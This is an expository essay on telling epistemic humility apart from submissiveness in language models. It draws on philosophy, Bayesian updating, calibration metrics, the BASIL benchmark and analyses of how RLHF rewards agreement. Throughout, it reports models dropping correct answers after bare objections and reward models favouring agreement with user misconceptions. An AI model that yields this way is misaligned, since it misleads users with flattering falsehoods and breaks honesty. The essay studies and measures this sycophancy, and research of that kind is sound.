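# Epistemic humility and submission to users in language models: how training mixes them and how to tell them apart

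## Two traits that can look alike

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further on human judgments of which replies are better. Two traits can affect how an assistant responds when a user disputes what it wrote. Epistemic humility means recognising the limits of one's knowledge and expressing confidence that matches them. Submissiveness means moving toward a user's position further than the user's evidence warrants. Either trait can make a reply sound modest, so training that rewards modest-sounding replies could strengthen submissiveness instead of humility.

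Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model correctly answers Canberra. The user writes back that this is wrong, and gives neither a reason nor another city. The usual name for a message that disputes or doubts an answer is pushback, and a change of answer after it is a reversal. Four replies are possible:

| | Sounds sure | Sounds unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the answer** | "The capital is Canberra. Sydney is larger, but Parliament sits in Canberra." | "I may be mistaken, but I still think it's Canberra." |
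| **Gives it up** | "You're right, the capital is Sydney." | "Now I'm not certain. Perhaps it's Sydney?" |

Suppose a model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the user disagrees without naming another city. If the model replies "You're right, the capital is Sydney", it has yielded completely without expressing doubt about either answer. A reply such as "I may be mistaken, but I still think it's Canberra" expresses doubt while keeping the original answer.

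Sounding unsure is not enough to make a model humble. A model that almost always correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital has little reason to doubt that answer, so the humble reply is to give it without a hedge (wording that lowers the confidence a reply conveys). The same hedge might be right if the question were about the population of a small Queensland town in 1911.

Not every reversal is submissive, either. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) reproduces an exchange in which a commercial model gave the exact time in Tokyo, then apologised and withdrew the answer when the user pointed out that it had no real-time access. The apology reads much like one a submissive model might offer over Canberra, but this user had given the model a decisive reason to change its answer.

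There is some evidence that real models can differ in manner while yielding to users to a similar degree. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) compares a model's judgment of a personal dispute when the user tells the story with its judgment of a neutral, third-person version, and counts a shift toward the user as deference. The models were about equally independent of the user but differed markedly in receptiveness, which is roughly how openly a reply engages with the other person's view. This finding concerns tone in moral disputes, so it applies to confidence about facts only by analogy. The paper also cites earlier work in which training models to be warmer made them affirm more of their users' false beliefs, so training can change two traits together even when they are distinct.

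### Humility and its excess

Philosophers disagree about what intellectual humility is. In *Intellectual Humility*, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) define it as proper attentiveness to, and owning of, one's intellectual limitations, such as gaps in knowledge, mistakes, a bad memory and missing skills. Attentiveness means that a limitation comes to mind when the occasion calls for it. Owning a limitation means believing that one has it, admitting it, caring about it, and regretting it without hostility. Caring and regret involve motives and feelings, and there is no agreed way to detect these in a language model. Believing and admitting at least have counterparts in text, and DeVilling accordingly treats machine humility as a pattern in a model's output, such as expressing uncertainty in proportion to confidence.

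Whitcomb and his co-authors reject the dictionary idea that humility is a low opinion of oneself. A humble person can rate her strengths accurately, and someone who underrates himself can still meet every criticism with hostility. They also reject the philosopher Allan Hazlett's proposal that humility means having proper beliefs about how well founded one's beliefs are. Their counterexample is a man who isn't humble because he makes proclamations about politics even though he knows that his opinions on current affairs are unjustified.

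Humility sometimes calls for deference. Whitcomb and colleagues expect humble people to defer more readily to others who lack the limitation in question, and to lose confidence in a cherished belief when they learn of reasons against it. In *The Puzzle of Humility and Disparity*, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2021) call an excess of humility servility. It can lead a person to defer without considering the credentials of the view or of whoever holds it. In one of their examples, a person is so preoccupied with the limits of his own evidence that he won't conclude that a flat-earther is making a serious mistake. A model does much the same thing when it stops saying that Canberra is Australia's capital because a user typed "wrong".

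In people, humility does not seem to come with meekness. Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues (2018), in *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility*, built a questionnaire based on the account of humility as owning one's limitations, and found that humility was associated with both openness and assertiveness. Their study does not show whether training produces the same pairing in a language model.

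In *Intellectual Servility and Timidity* (2018), Tanesini argues that servile people's low opinion of themselves serves a need for acceptance, which leads them to flatter the powerful and parrot their views. They usually do underrate themselves, but that alone is not what makes them servile. She distinguishes servility from timidity, in which a person knows that someone else is wrong but keeps quiet for fear of rejection.

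The difference between these accounts matters for language models because a transcript can show that a model deferred without checking credentials, but not that it needed acceptance, and it may have no such need. This is a reason to define submissiveness by how far an answer moves relative to the evidence, and to leave the cause open.

### Treating others as evidence, or seeking their approval

The social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew a related distinction in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), between two ways other people change what a person says. Informational influence leads someone to accept what another person says as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads someone to conform to another's expectations, typically to win approval or avoid ridicule. The two usually occur together, but people can voice opinions they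 don't believe to fit in, and they can learn from an opponent they have no wish to please.

Their experiment used Solomon Asch's line-matching task, in which a student says which of three lines matches a fourth after the other participants have unanimously given an obviously wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction over two series of 18 judgments. Students behind partitions, who pressed buttons instead of speaking, made 5.92. Other students behind partitions were told that they formed a team and that the five most accurate teams out of twenty would win Broadway tickets. They made 12.47 errors, more than twice as many as the students behind partitions without a team. Seven of the fifteen students on teams mentioned feeling obliged to the others, and none of those without a team did. The groups were small, but the effect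 is hard to explain by evidence alone, since the lines and the wrong answers were the same with or without a team.

Informational influence probably contributed too, because even students behind partitions and without a team made far more errors than Asch's control subjects, who judged alone and averaged less than one.

Deutsch and Gerard also expected uncertainty to make people more open to both kinds of influence. Students did make somewhat more of these errors when they judged the lines from memory (2.60, against 2.20 with the lines in view). This makes a language model's behavior harder to diagnose. A model that gives up uncertain answers more often than confident ones may be treating the user as a source of evidence. It may also have a trained tendency to please, which has more effect when the model is unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply the 1955 reasoning to language models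 in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, and warn that tests may conflate the two if they ignore the model's uncertainty before the pushback.

### Sycophancy, a contested umbrella term

Most research on models that give way to users uses the term "sycophancy", which covers excessive accommodation in general, including praise and validation. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the model accommodates the user's position or the user as a person, and whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. Agreeing that Australia's capital is Sydney is explicit and concerns a position. Praising the user's grasp of geography is explicit and concerns the person. Helping to plan a visit to "the capital, Sydney" without correcting the mistake is implicit and concerns a position. Of the 70 papers, 44 dealt with explicit capitulation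 on checkable claims, and only one dealt with implicit deference about a user's competence or character.

The same team asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from highly non-sycophantic to highly sycophantic. Nearly all the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, although averaging the ratings of all 106 gave a very stable ranking (0.960). The behaviour ranked most sycophantic was changing from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback, so submissiveness about facts is close to the least disputed part of what the term covers.

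The disagreement affects how models are ranked. SycEval, a benchmark that confronts models with factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model. ELEPHANT, a benchmark of validation and framing in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the two benchmarks measuring different behaviours, which seems right. Calling a model "less sycophantic" therefore tells a reader little without naming the behaviour.

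*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects to the word "sycophantic". It argues that a sycophant fawns on someone important to gain an advantage, whereas a language model has no interests to advance. Ye and her co-authors avoid this problem by treating sycophancy as a pattern in outputs, without assuming anything about intent. Defining submissiveness in terms of evidence also avoids it.

### How preference training works

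A language model's initial training, on large amounts of text, teaches it only to continue text. DeVilling summarises the three stages that then turn it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good responses. Next, raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses so that those the raters picked tend to score higher than those they rejected. In the last stage, the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure called reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The whole process is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and "preference training" covers RLHF and related methods.

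The basic training method doesn't separately check answers against the facts. If one reply says Australia's capital is Canberra and another says it is Sydney, the reward model scores each according to what raters tended to prefer. The scores tend to favor true answers when raters check facts, but they can also favor agreement if raters like it, or penalize hedging if raters see it as weakness.

### Calibration, and where confidence comes from

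The standard yardstick for confidence is calibration, its match with accuracy. In the example of Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, answers that carry 45% confidence should prove right 45 times in 100. Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the mismatch into a single number. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

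$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Take a model that answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 | 5 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 20 | 4 |

The ECE is 9 percentage points. Ulmer and colleagues found calibration errors of up to 44% in commercial models. The ECE ignores direction, so too much doubt raises it as much as too little. It also doesn't measure whether confidence helps the user tell good answers from bad. This model got 67% of its answers right, so it could have scored a perfect zero by attaching 67% confidence to every answer.

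The confidence figures can come from four places, which *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares on the same questions:

- **A stated number.** The model gives a percentage along with its answer.
- **Wording.** Researchers map phrases such as "probably" onto probabilities.
- **Token probabilities.** Before each word or word fragment (a token), the model computes a probability for every candidate. The figure for "Canberra" at the point where the answer goes is a measure of confidence.
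- **Agreement across samples.** One asks the same question many times in separate conversations and counts. Nineteen Canberras in twenty make 95%.

Users ordinarily see only the number and the wording, which together make up expressed confidence.

All four have known faults. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in broad evaluations of stated confidence, models are systematically overconfident, the phrasing of the prompt has large effects, and no way of asking is best everywhere. Token probabilities shift with length and syntax, as Guo and colleagues point out, and sampling gives only a coarse picture. Wording is vaguer still. In studies collected by Ulmer and his co-authors, people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. Speakers also hedge out of politeness, especially toward someone of higher status, so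 a reader can mistake deference for doubt. Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities work better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same.

DeVilling argues that calibration is not humility, because a calibrated model can still mislead by how it speaks. How much this matters depends on the choice of signal. If a model has 70% confidence in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, it is perfectly calibrated on those questions. But if every reply reads "The answer is X", users who trust the replies will be wrong 30% of the time, with no warning. Like the man with the unjustified political opinions, the model is privately accurate about how much it knows but speaks immodestly.

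The paper is conceptual and offers no new data, and its conclusion depends on which signal one scores. If a flat assertion conveys something near 100% confidence, the wording of those 50 replies is overconfident, with an ECE of about 30 points. Calibrating expressed confidence would therefore achieve much of what DeVilling asks for, but a model could match its wording to its accuracy on all 50 questions and still abandon every correct answer as soon as the user wrote "wrong".

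## How far an objection should move an answer

Diagnosing submissiveness takes some idea of how far a user's evidence warrants moving an answer. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that tells someone how to revise a degree of confidence on learning something new. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 that an answer is wrong mean the same as 90% confidence that it is right. For an objection, the rule is:

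$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{objection})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{objection})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{right})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio: how many times more often users object to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose they object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The ratio is 3, so a bare objection such as "that's wrong" triples the odds of error. Counting gives the same result, for a calibrated model that gives 100 answers at each level of confidence:

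| Confidence before | Right answers that draw an objection | Wrong answers that draw an objection | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 18/24 = 75% |
| 60% | 12 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 12/36 = 33% |

A model that was 90% confident should fall to 75% and keep its answer. A model that was 60% confident should fall to 33% and withdraw it, because the answer is now probably wrong. A model should be at least 99% confident that Canberra is Australia's capital, and the same objection would lower 99% only to 97%. Humility can therefore require a model to lower its confidence without changing its answer. A test that records only whether the answer changed would miss this, which is one reason to use continuous measures of deference such as the Pander Score.

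When a user doesn't object, that is also evidence that the answer is right. Of the 100 answers given at 90% confidence, 76 draw no objection, and 72 of those (95%) are right. Over many conversations, the small increases in confidence when users don't object should balance the larger decreases when they do, so a model that only ever lowers its confidence will end up too doubtful.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) divides users' messages into evidence, which supplies new information, and pressure, which asserts disagreement without any. Its example of pressure is "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The division is useful for building tests, but it isn't quite right by the Bayesian standard. If users send that message more often when the answer is wrong, it carries some information, and the model should become slightly less confident.

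### Repetition, expertise, reasons and alternatives

When a user writes "wrong" three times, the messages are not three independent objections. If a model treated them as independent and tripled the odds that its answer was wrong each time, its confidence would fall from 90% to 75% after the first message and to 25% after the third. But a repeated objection is evidence only to the extent that users persist more when the answer is wrong. If users who have objected once repeat themselves 90% of the time when the answer is wrong and 80% of the time when it is right, the likelihood ratio for the second message is 1.125, and confidence falls only from 75% to 73%.

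The same goes when many people share a view. The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, points out that people who hold a view because their teacher held it add nothing to the evidence of the teacher's opinion: "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Yet language models seem to give extra weight to repeated evidence. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received three pieces of evidence about a claim, then three more copies of one of them. The copies changed the models' judgments appreciably in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

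Claimed expertise can justify a larger move. Suppose that real experts object to 60% of wrong answers but only 3% of right ones. The ratio of these rates is 20, so a model that was 90% confident in its answer should fall to 31%. But anyone can type "I'm a geographer". If half of those who claim expertise have it, and the rest object as ordinary users do, the ratio is about 5 and the model should fall only to 63%. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give evidence, even when nothing in the conversation verifies the claim.

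When a user gives a reason for an objection, the model doesn't have to rely entirely on the user's word, because it can check the reason. The user who pointed out that a model had no access to the time in Tokyo needed no credentials. A bad reason can make an objection weaker than one with no reason. If a user says that Australia's capital is Sydney "because that's the biggest city", the reason shows how the user probably went wrong.

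Withdrawing an answer doesn't commit the model to the user's alternative, either. Suppose the model again gives its answer a 60% chance of being right and splits the other 40% evenly among four other candidates. After a bare objection, the original answer falls to 33% and each of the others rises to 17%, so the original is probably wrong but still the best single guess. Now suppose the user names one of the four. If users who object to a wrong answer name the right one half the time and otherwise pick at random from the remaining candidates, while those who object to a right answer always pick at random, the named candidate rises from its initial 10% to 33%. That is level with the original, and the other three share the last third, so the sensible reply is that the model doesn't know. Giving up one answer means accepting the other only when the question is yes-or-no.

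Models may not draw this distinction well. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the user's disagreement from the alternative the user supplied, and found that for short factual answers the alternative accounted for almost all of the effect on the model's answer. A named alternative carries information, so giving it some weight can be reasonable. But the model is being submissive when it adopts the alternative on evidence that justifies only doubting its original answer.

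### BASIL: comparing a model with its own probabilities

The examples above assume that someone knows how often users object. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, avoid the need for this by testing whether a model's stated probabilities fit together. The name stands for Bayesian Assessment of Sycophancy in LLMs, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Ask the model for a prior, its probability for some outcome $X$, such as two negotiators reaching a deal.
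2. Ask how likely a piece of evidence $E$ would be if the outcome occurred, and how likely if it didn't. The evidence might be that both negotiators are willing to compromise.
3. Ask for a posterior, the model's probability for the outcome given the evidence.
4. Compute the posterior $P^*$ that Bayes' rule implies from the answers to steps 1 and 2.
5. Ask for the posterior again after attributing the prediction to a named third person ("Emma believes..."), and then to the user ("I believe...").

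The formula in step 4 is:

$$P^*(X\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)+P(E\mid \neg X)\,(1-P(X))}$$

Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance of a deal, and a 60% chance of seeing the evidence if there is a deal and 20% if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the evidence should raise its estimate of a deal to 67%. If its estimate is 70% on the evidence alone, 72% when Emma expects a deal and 85% when the user does, its error has grown from 3 points to 18, and 13 of those points come from the speaker being the user instead of Emma.

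Atwell and colleagues used two measures. One is the change in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) when the opinion belongs to the user instead of a third person. The other is the change in Bayesian error, the typical distance between the stated posterior and the implied one. They applied both to forecasts of how conversations would end, judgments of whether actions were moral, and judgments of whether behaviour was socially acceptable, with the country as the evidence. The first measure gave these results when models stated a single probability:

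| Model | Shift when a third person holds the opinion | Further shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

All six shifts toward the user were statistically significant, but their sizes differ greatly. With natural logarithms, a shift of 1.163 multiplies the odds by 3.2, slightly more than the bare objection did in the earlier example, and the only change to the prompt was replacing a name with "I". For Claude Haiku 4.5, the odds rise by about 7%. GPT-4o mini moved mainly because somebody held the opinion, and it hardly mattered who. Without the third-person control, its whole shift would have looked like sycophancy. These are all small or inexpensive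 models, so the figures are weak evidence about the most capable current ones.

The results on Bayesian error are harder to interpret. With no opinion in the prompt, the error already ranged from 0.197 for GPT-4o mini to 0.454 for Mistral, with probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the user's opinion changed the error by between −0.032 and +0.059, which is much smaller than the error the models already had. The opinion raised the error where a model had already moved too far on the evidence, and usually lowered it where the model had moved too little. Atwell and colleagues call the improvement a "compensatory distortion", since the model gets closer to the right number for the wrong reason. The increase in error is close to plain arithmetic, because raising an estimate that is already too high must widen the gap.

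BASIL computes its target, the implied posterior, from the evidence alone, so it would count a model as wrong for reasonably giving the user's opinion a little weight. The third-person comparison deals with this only if the user and the stranger are equally well informed. Someone who took part in a negotiation might know more about it than Emma does.

The first of two kinds of remedy Atwell and colleagues tried was to adjust the models' probabilities after the models had given them. They fitted the priors to known outcomes, which cut the Brier score (the average squared gap between probabilities and outcomes) from 0.296 to 0.158. They then scaled the posteriors to match. Adjusting both reduced Bayesian error, but adjusting only the priors increased it.

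The second remedy is further training, which the researchers tested on the smallest Llama. BayesSFT trains the model to repeat its own 600 most coherent posteriors whether the prompt contains no opinion, a third person's opinion or the user's. BayesDPO shows it pairs of posteriors and rewards the one closer to Bayes' rule. The extra shift toward the user fell from 1.163 to 0.120 with BayesSFT and to 0.408 with BayesDPO. The BayesSFT figure overstates the improvement, because it fell partly as a result of the model yielding more to third persons, toward whom the shift rose from roughly zero to 0.657. When the researchers sampled five answers per question, the total shift rose from 0.505 to 0.774 under BayesSFT but fell to 0.344 under BayesDPO. On this evidence, BayesDPO looks like the better method.

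### Unknown reliability, incoherent numbers and matters of taste

In a real conversation, nobody tells the model how reliable the user is. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) acknowledge this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging updates but don't assume that models follow it. In their experiments, which vary the source of a claim, models update more when the source is described as more accurate.

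A model often needs only a rough idea of how reliable its users' objections are. An objection makes an answer more likely wrong than right only if its likelihood ratio (how many times as common the objection is after wrong answers as after right ones) exceeds the prior odds that the answer was right. The ratio must be above 1.5 if the model was 60% confident, above 9 at 90%, and above 99 at 99%. A model can be very unsure how good its users are at spotting errors and still be sure that a bare "wrong" isn't 99 times as common after wrong answers. The uncertainty matters most at 70% or 80% confidence, where a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 5 can lead to different replies.

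A more serious difficulty is that the model's own numbers can be undefined or extreme. In BASIL, 6.3% of the implied posteriors were undefined, and 16.7% were exactly 0 or 1. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio means that the model assigned the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. Bayes' rule then requires complete certainty in the other, so a coherence test built on such answers measures very little.

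Studies that apply the Bayesian standard disagree on whether models update too much or too little. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models followed Bayes' rule more consistently, but that every model tested updated too little. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that opposing advice moved a model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it would move an ideal Bayesian observer's, compared with 1.095 times for supporting advice. The two studies used different kinds of evidence, so they could both be right. Models might underreact to information in general and overreact to contradiction.

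BASIL's reliance on coherence is an advantage on matters of taste and value, which have no answer key. It can show that a model judges an action more leniently when the user approves of it than when Emma does. But coherence is a weak requirement, because a model that gave enormous weight to users' moral opinions, and stated probabilities to match, could pass while agreeing with everyone. How much a user's word should count also depends on the question. It is nearly decisive on whether she enjoyed a film, but much less so on whether the plot makes sense.

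An answer key doesn't settle whether a particular change of answer was warranted. Shapira and colleagues argue for judging an update by the support available at the time, because credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. In the earlier table, the model at 60% withdraws 36 answers after objections, 12 of which were right, and the model at 90% keeps 24, 6 of which were wrong. These mistakes aren't signs of submissiveness or stubbornness, since both models made the best choices they could on the available evidence. Outcomes still matter when taken over many answers. If only half of the 24 answers kept at 75% confidence had been right, the model would have been overestimating its own accuracy or underestimating that of its users.

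### How much to concede to an equal

Philosophers have debated a simpler version of the problem, in which two people have the same evidence and similar abilities but reach different conclusions. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view. He counts someone as your peer if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken in a disagreement. On this view, when you learn that a peer disagrees with you, you should be 50% confident that you are right.

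His argument is a reductio. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right each time you disagreed, then after enough disagreements you could conclude that you were the better judge. But you would have learned only that the two of you often disagree, which isn't evidence that you judge better.

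Elga's general rule also covers people who are better or worse judges than you. Your confidence after a disagreement should equal the probability you would have given, before working through the question, to being right if such a disagreement arose in those circumstances. The table of objections calculates this probability. On its figures, a user who objects is the model's peer only when the model started at 75%. The circumstances can change how much an objection should count. If many people believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, an objection to "Canberra" should lower the model's confidence less than an objection to some other answer given with the same confidence.

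Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, supports a similar view with the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each should give the two answers roughly equal credence. If one friend instead gets $450, more than the whole bill, the other can all but ignore that answer.

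High confidence alone doesn't explain the difference. Christensen imagines a friend with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. You add up the numbers on the ticket and find that it lost, as you expected, but she adds them up and finds that it won. You were right to be almost certain, yet you should now be far less so, because she is no more likely than you to have made a mistake in adding. With the $450 answer, by contrast, you have an extremely reliable check that she apparently didn't make. In both cases you have to assess the disagreement independently of the reasoning in dispute, so you can't conclude that she is wrong just because you got $43.

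Kelly objects that the equal weight view throws away the original evidence. Suppose two people see the same evidence, which in fact supports a hypothesis to degree 0.2. One believes the hypothesis to degree 0.2 and the other to degree 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, however strong the evidence was. On Kelly's total evidence view, the person who judged the evidence correctly should move up from 0.2, but not as far as 0.5. Kelly also holds that a mathematician with a sound proof that every colleague rejects should become less sure of it, because "misleading evidence is evidence nonetheless".

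Elga and Kelly disagree about whether someone who has reasoned well may concede less, given that good and bad reasoning can feel the same from the inside. For a language model, Elga's rule requires only a record of how often the model is right in similar circumstances, which a developer can measure. Kelly's would also let a model with a valid derivation concede less than one with the same record and a faulty derivation. Kelly's rule seems fairer to good reasoning, but it is harder to test because someone has to assess the derivation itself.

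The debate over the equal weight view is unsettled. Elga raises the worry that the view leads to "spinelessness", a duty to suspend judgment on every question that divides one's peers, though he argues that it doesn't. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, notes that philosophers dispute the equal weight view too, so anyone who accepts it has to become less confident in it. But even the equal weight view does little to justify a model's submission to users. Elga holds that giving a peer's judgment more weight than one's own is just as illegitimate as giving it less. A model that switches to "Sydney" because a user insists on it is treating the user's judgment as better than its own, and it would need some reason to think so.

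## How preference training comes to reward agreement

If raters favour replies that agree with the user, preference training can teach a model to give users' opinions too much weight. Researchers had suggested this by 2022, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues gathered the first detailed evidence for it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023).

### What raters preferred

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a rater chose the reply. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs it hadn't seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on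 the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response raters chose, though an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. The effects were small, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points with everything else equal. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful responses, so these raters rewarded both truth and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

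To study that conflict, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and compared three kinds of reply to a user who stated one: convincing agreement, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. The 45% figure is more informative than the 95% figure, which may largely reflect a preference for fuller and better-written replies. The bare corrections gave no details, while each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts.

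Crowdworkers who chose between responses that agreed with a misconception and responses that corrected it with an explanation mostly preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and they weren't the users who had stated the misconceptions. Their mistakes therefore seem to come more from failing to spot falsehoods than from wanting to hear agreement. Either cause could train a reward model to favour agreement, but better fact-checking would fix only the failure to spot falsehoods.

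Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. With N up to 32, it made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. It worked better when the same reward model scored each conversation with a request for truthful replies placed before it. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what users liked. It already did both when that stage began, so the researchers suspected that earlier training also contributed.

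Agreement isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines when raters reward it. The researchers graded replies in three datasets of human comparisons and classified the users' claims. The figures below give, in percentage points, the probability that the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the other reply did, minus the probability that it agreed less.

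| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters often rewarded agreement where it was appropriate, which weakens the idea that they simply like flattery. But if most users in a dataset are right, even sound ratings will often reward agreement, and the model may learn to agree with users who are wrong as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

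### How optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when optimisation makes a model agree with false claims more often. Suppose a user writes "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney". Before preference training, the model gives each possible reply $y$ to this prompt $x$ some probability $\pi_0(y\mid x)$. The training seeks a high average reward $r$ but charges a penalty for moving away from those starting probabilities. A number $\beta$ sets the pressure, and a higher $\beta$ means that reward counts for more against the penalty. The ideal solution is

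$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. This kind of training multiplies the probability of each reply the starting model could already give by a weight that grows exponentially with the reply's reward, so it adds no new replies.

Now let $A$ be 1 for a reply that agrees with the false claim and 0 for one that corrects it. The new share of agreement is the average of $A e^{\beta r}$ divided by $Z$, and the old share is the average of $A$. Subtracting gives the covariance theorem:

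$$P_\beta(A=1)-P_0(A=1)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_0(A,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

Since $Z$ is positive, agreement rises exactly when it covaries positively with the weight, or in other words when agreeing replies have a higher average weight than correcting ones. If $p$ is the share of agreement at the start, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies, the change can also be written as

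$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees with the claim. A model that answers "Canberra" whatever the user believes gives optimisation very little to amplify. The table shows what happens if every agreeing reply earns one point more than every correcting reply:

| Agreement before training | After, with $\beta=1$ | After, with $\beta=5$ |
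|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99% |
| 20% | 40% | 97% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 13% |

The protection is strong under moderate optimisation, but heavy optimisation can still make a rare reply common unless its initial probability is zero.

Under a given moderate pressure, agreement grows most on questions where the starting model was already divided between answers. This is one way a trained tendency to please could come to resemble honest doubt.

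When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is approximately $1+\beta r$, and the change in agreement is approximately

$$\beta\,p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

Under light optimisation, then, agreement rises if agreeing replies earn a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Under heavier optimisation, comparing the means can give the wrong prediction, because the exponential gives great weight to rare high scores. Suppose all agreeing replies score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which explain the point unusually well, score 5. The mean score for corrections is 0.25, so light optimisation increases agreement. But at $\beta=1$, corrections have an average weight of 8.4 and agreeing replies have a weight of 2.7, so agreement falls.

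### How rater bias enters the reward

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that a rater prefers one reply to another:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

The formula can be rearranged to show that the difference in reward between two replies equals the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply. If the formula fits the raters' preferences and there is enough data, this average equals the gap in mean reward between the two kinds of reply. If the formula fits badly, the conclusion holds only when the bias exceeds a bound that depends on how badly it fits.

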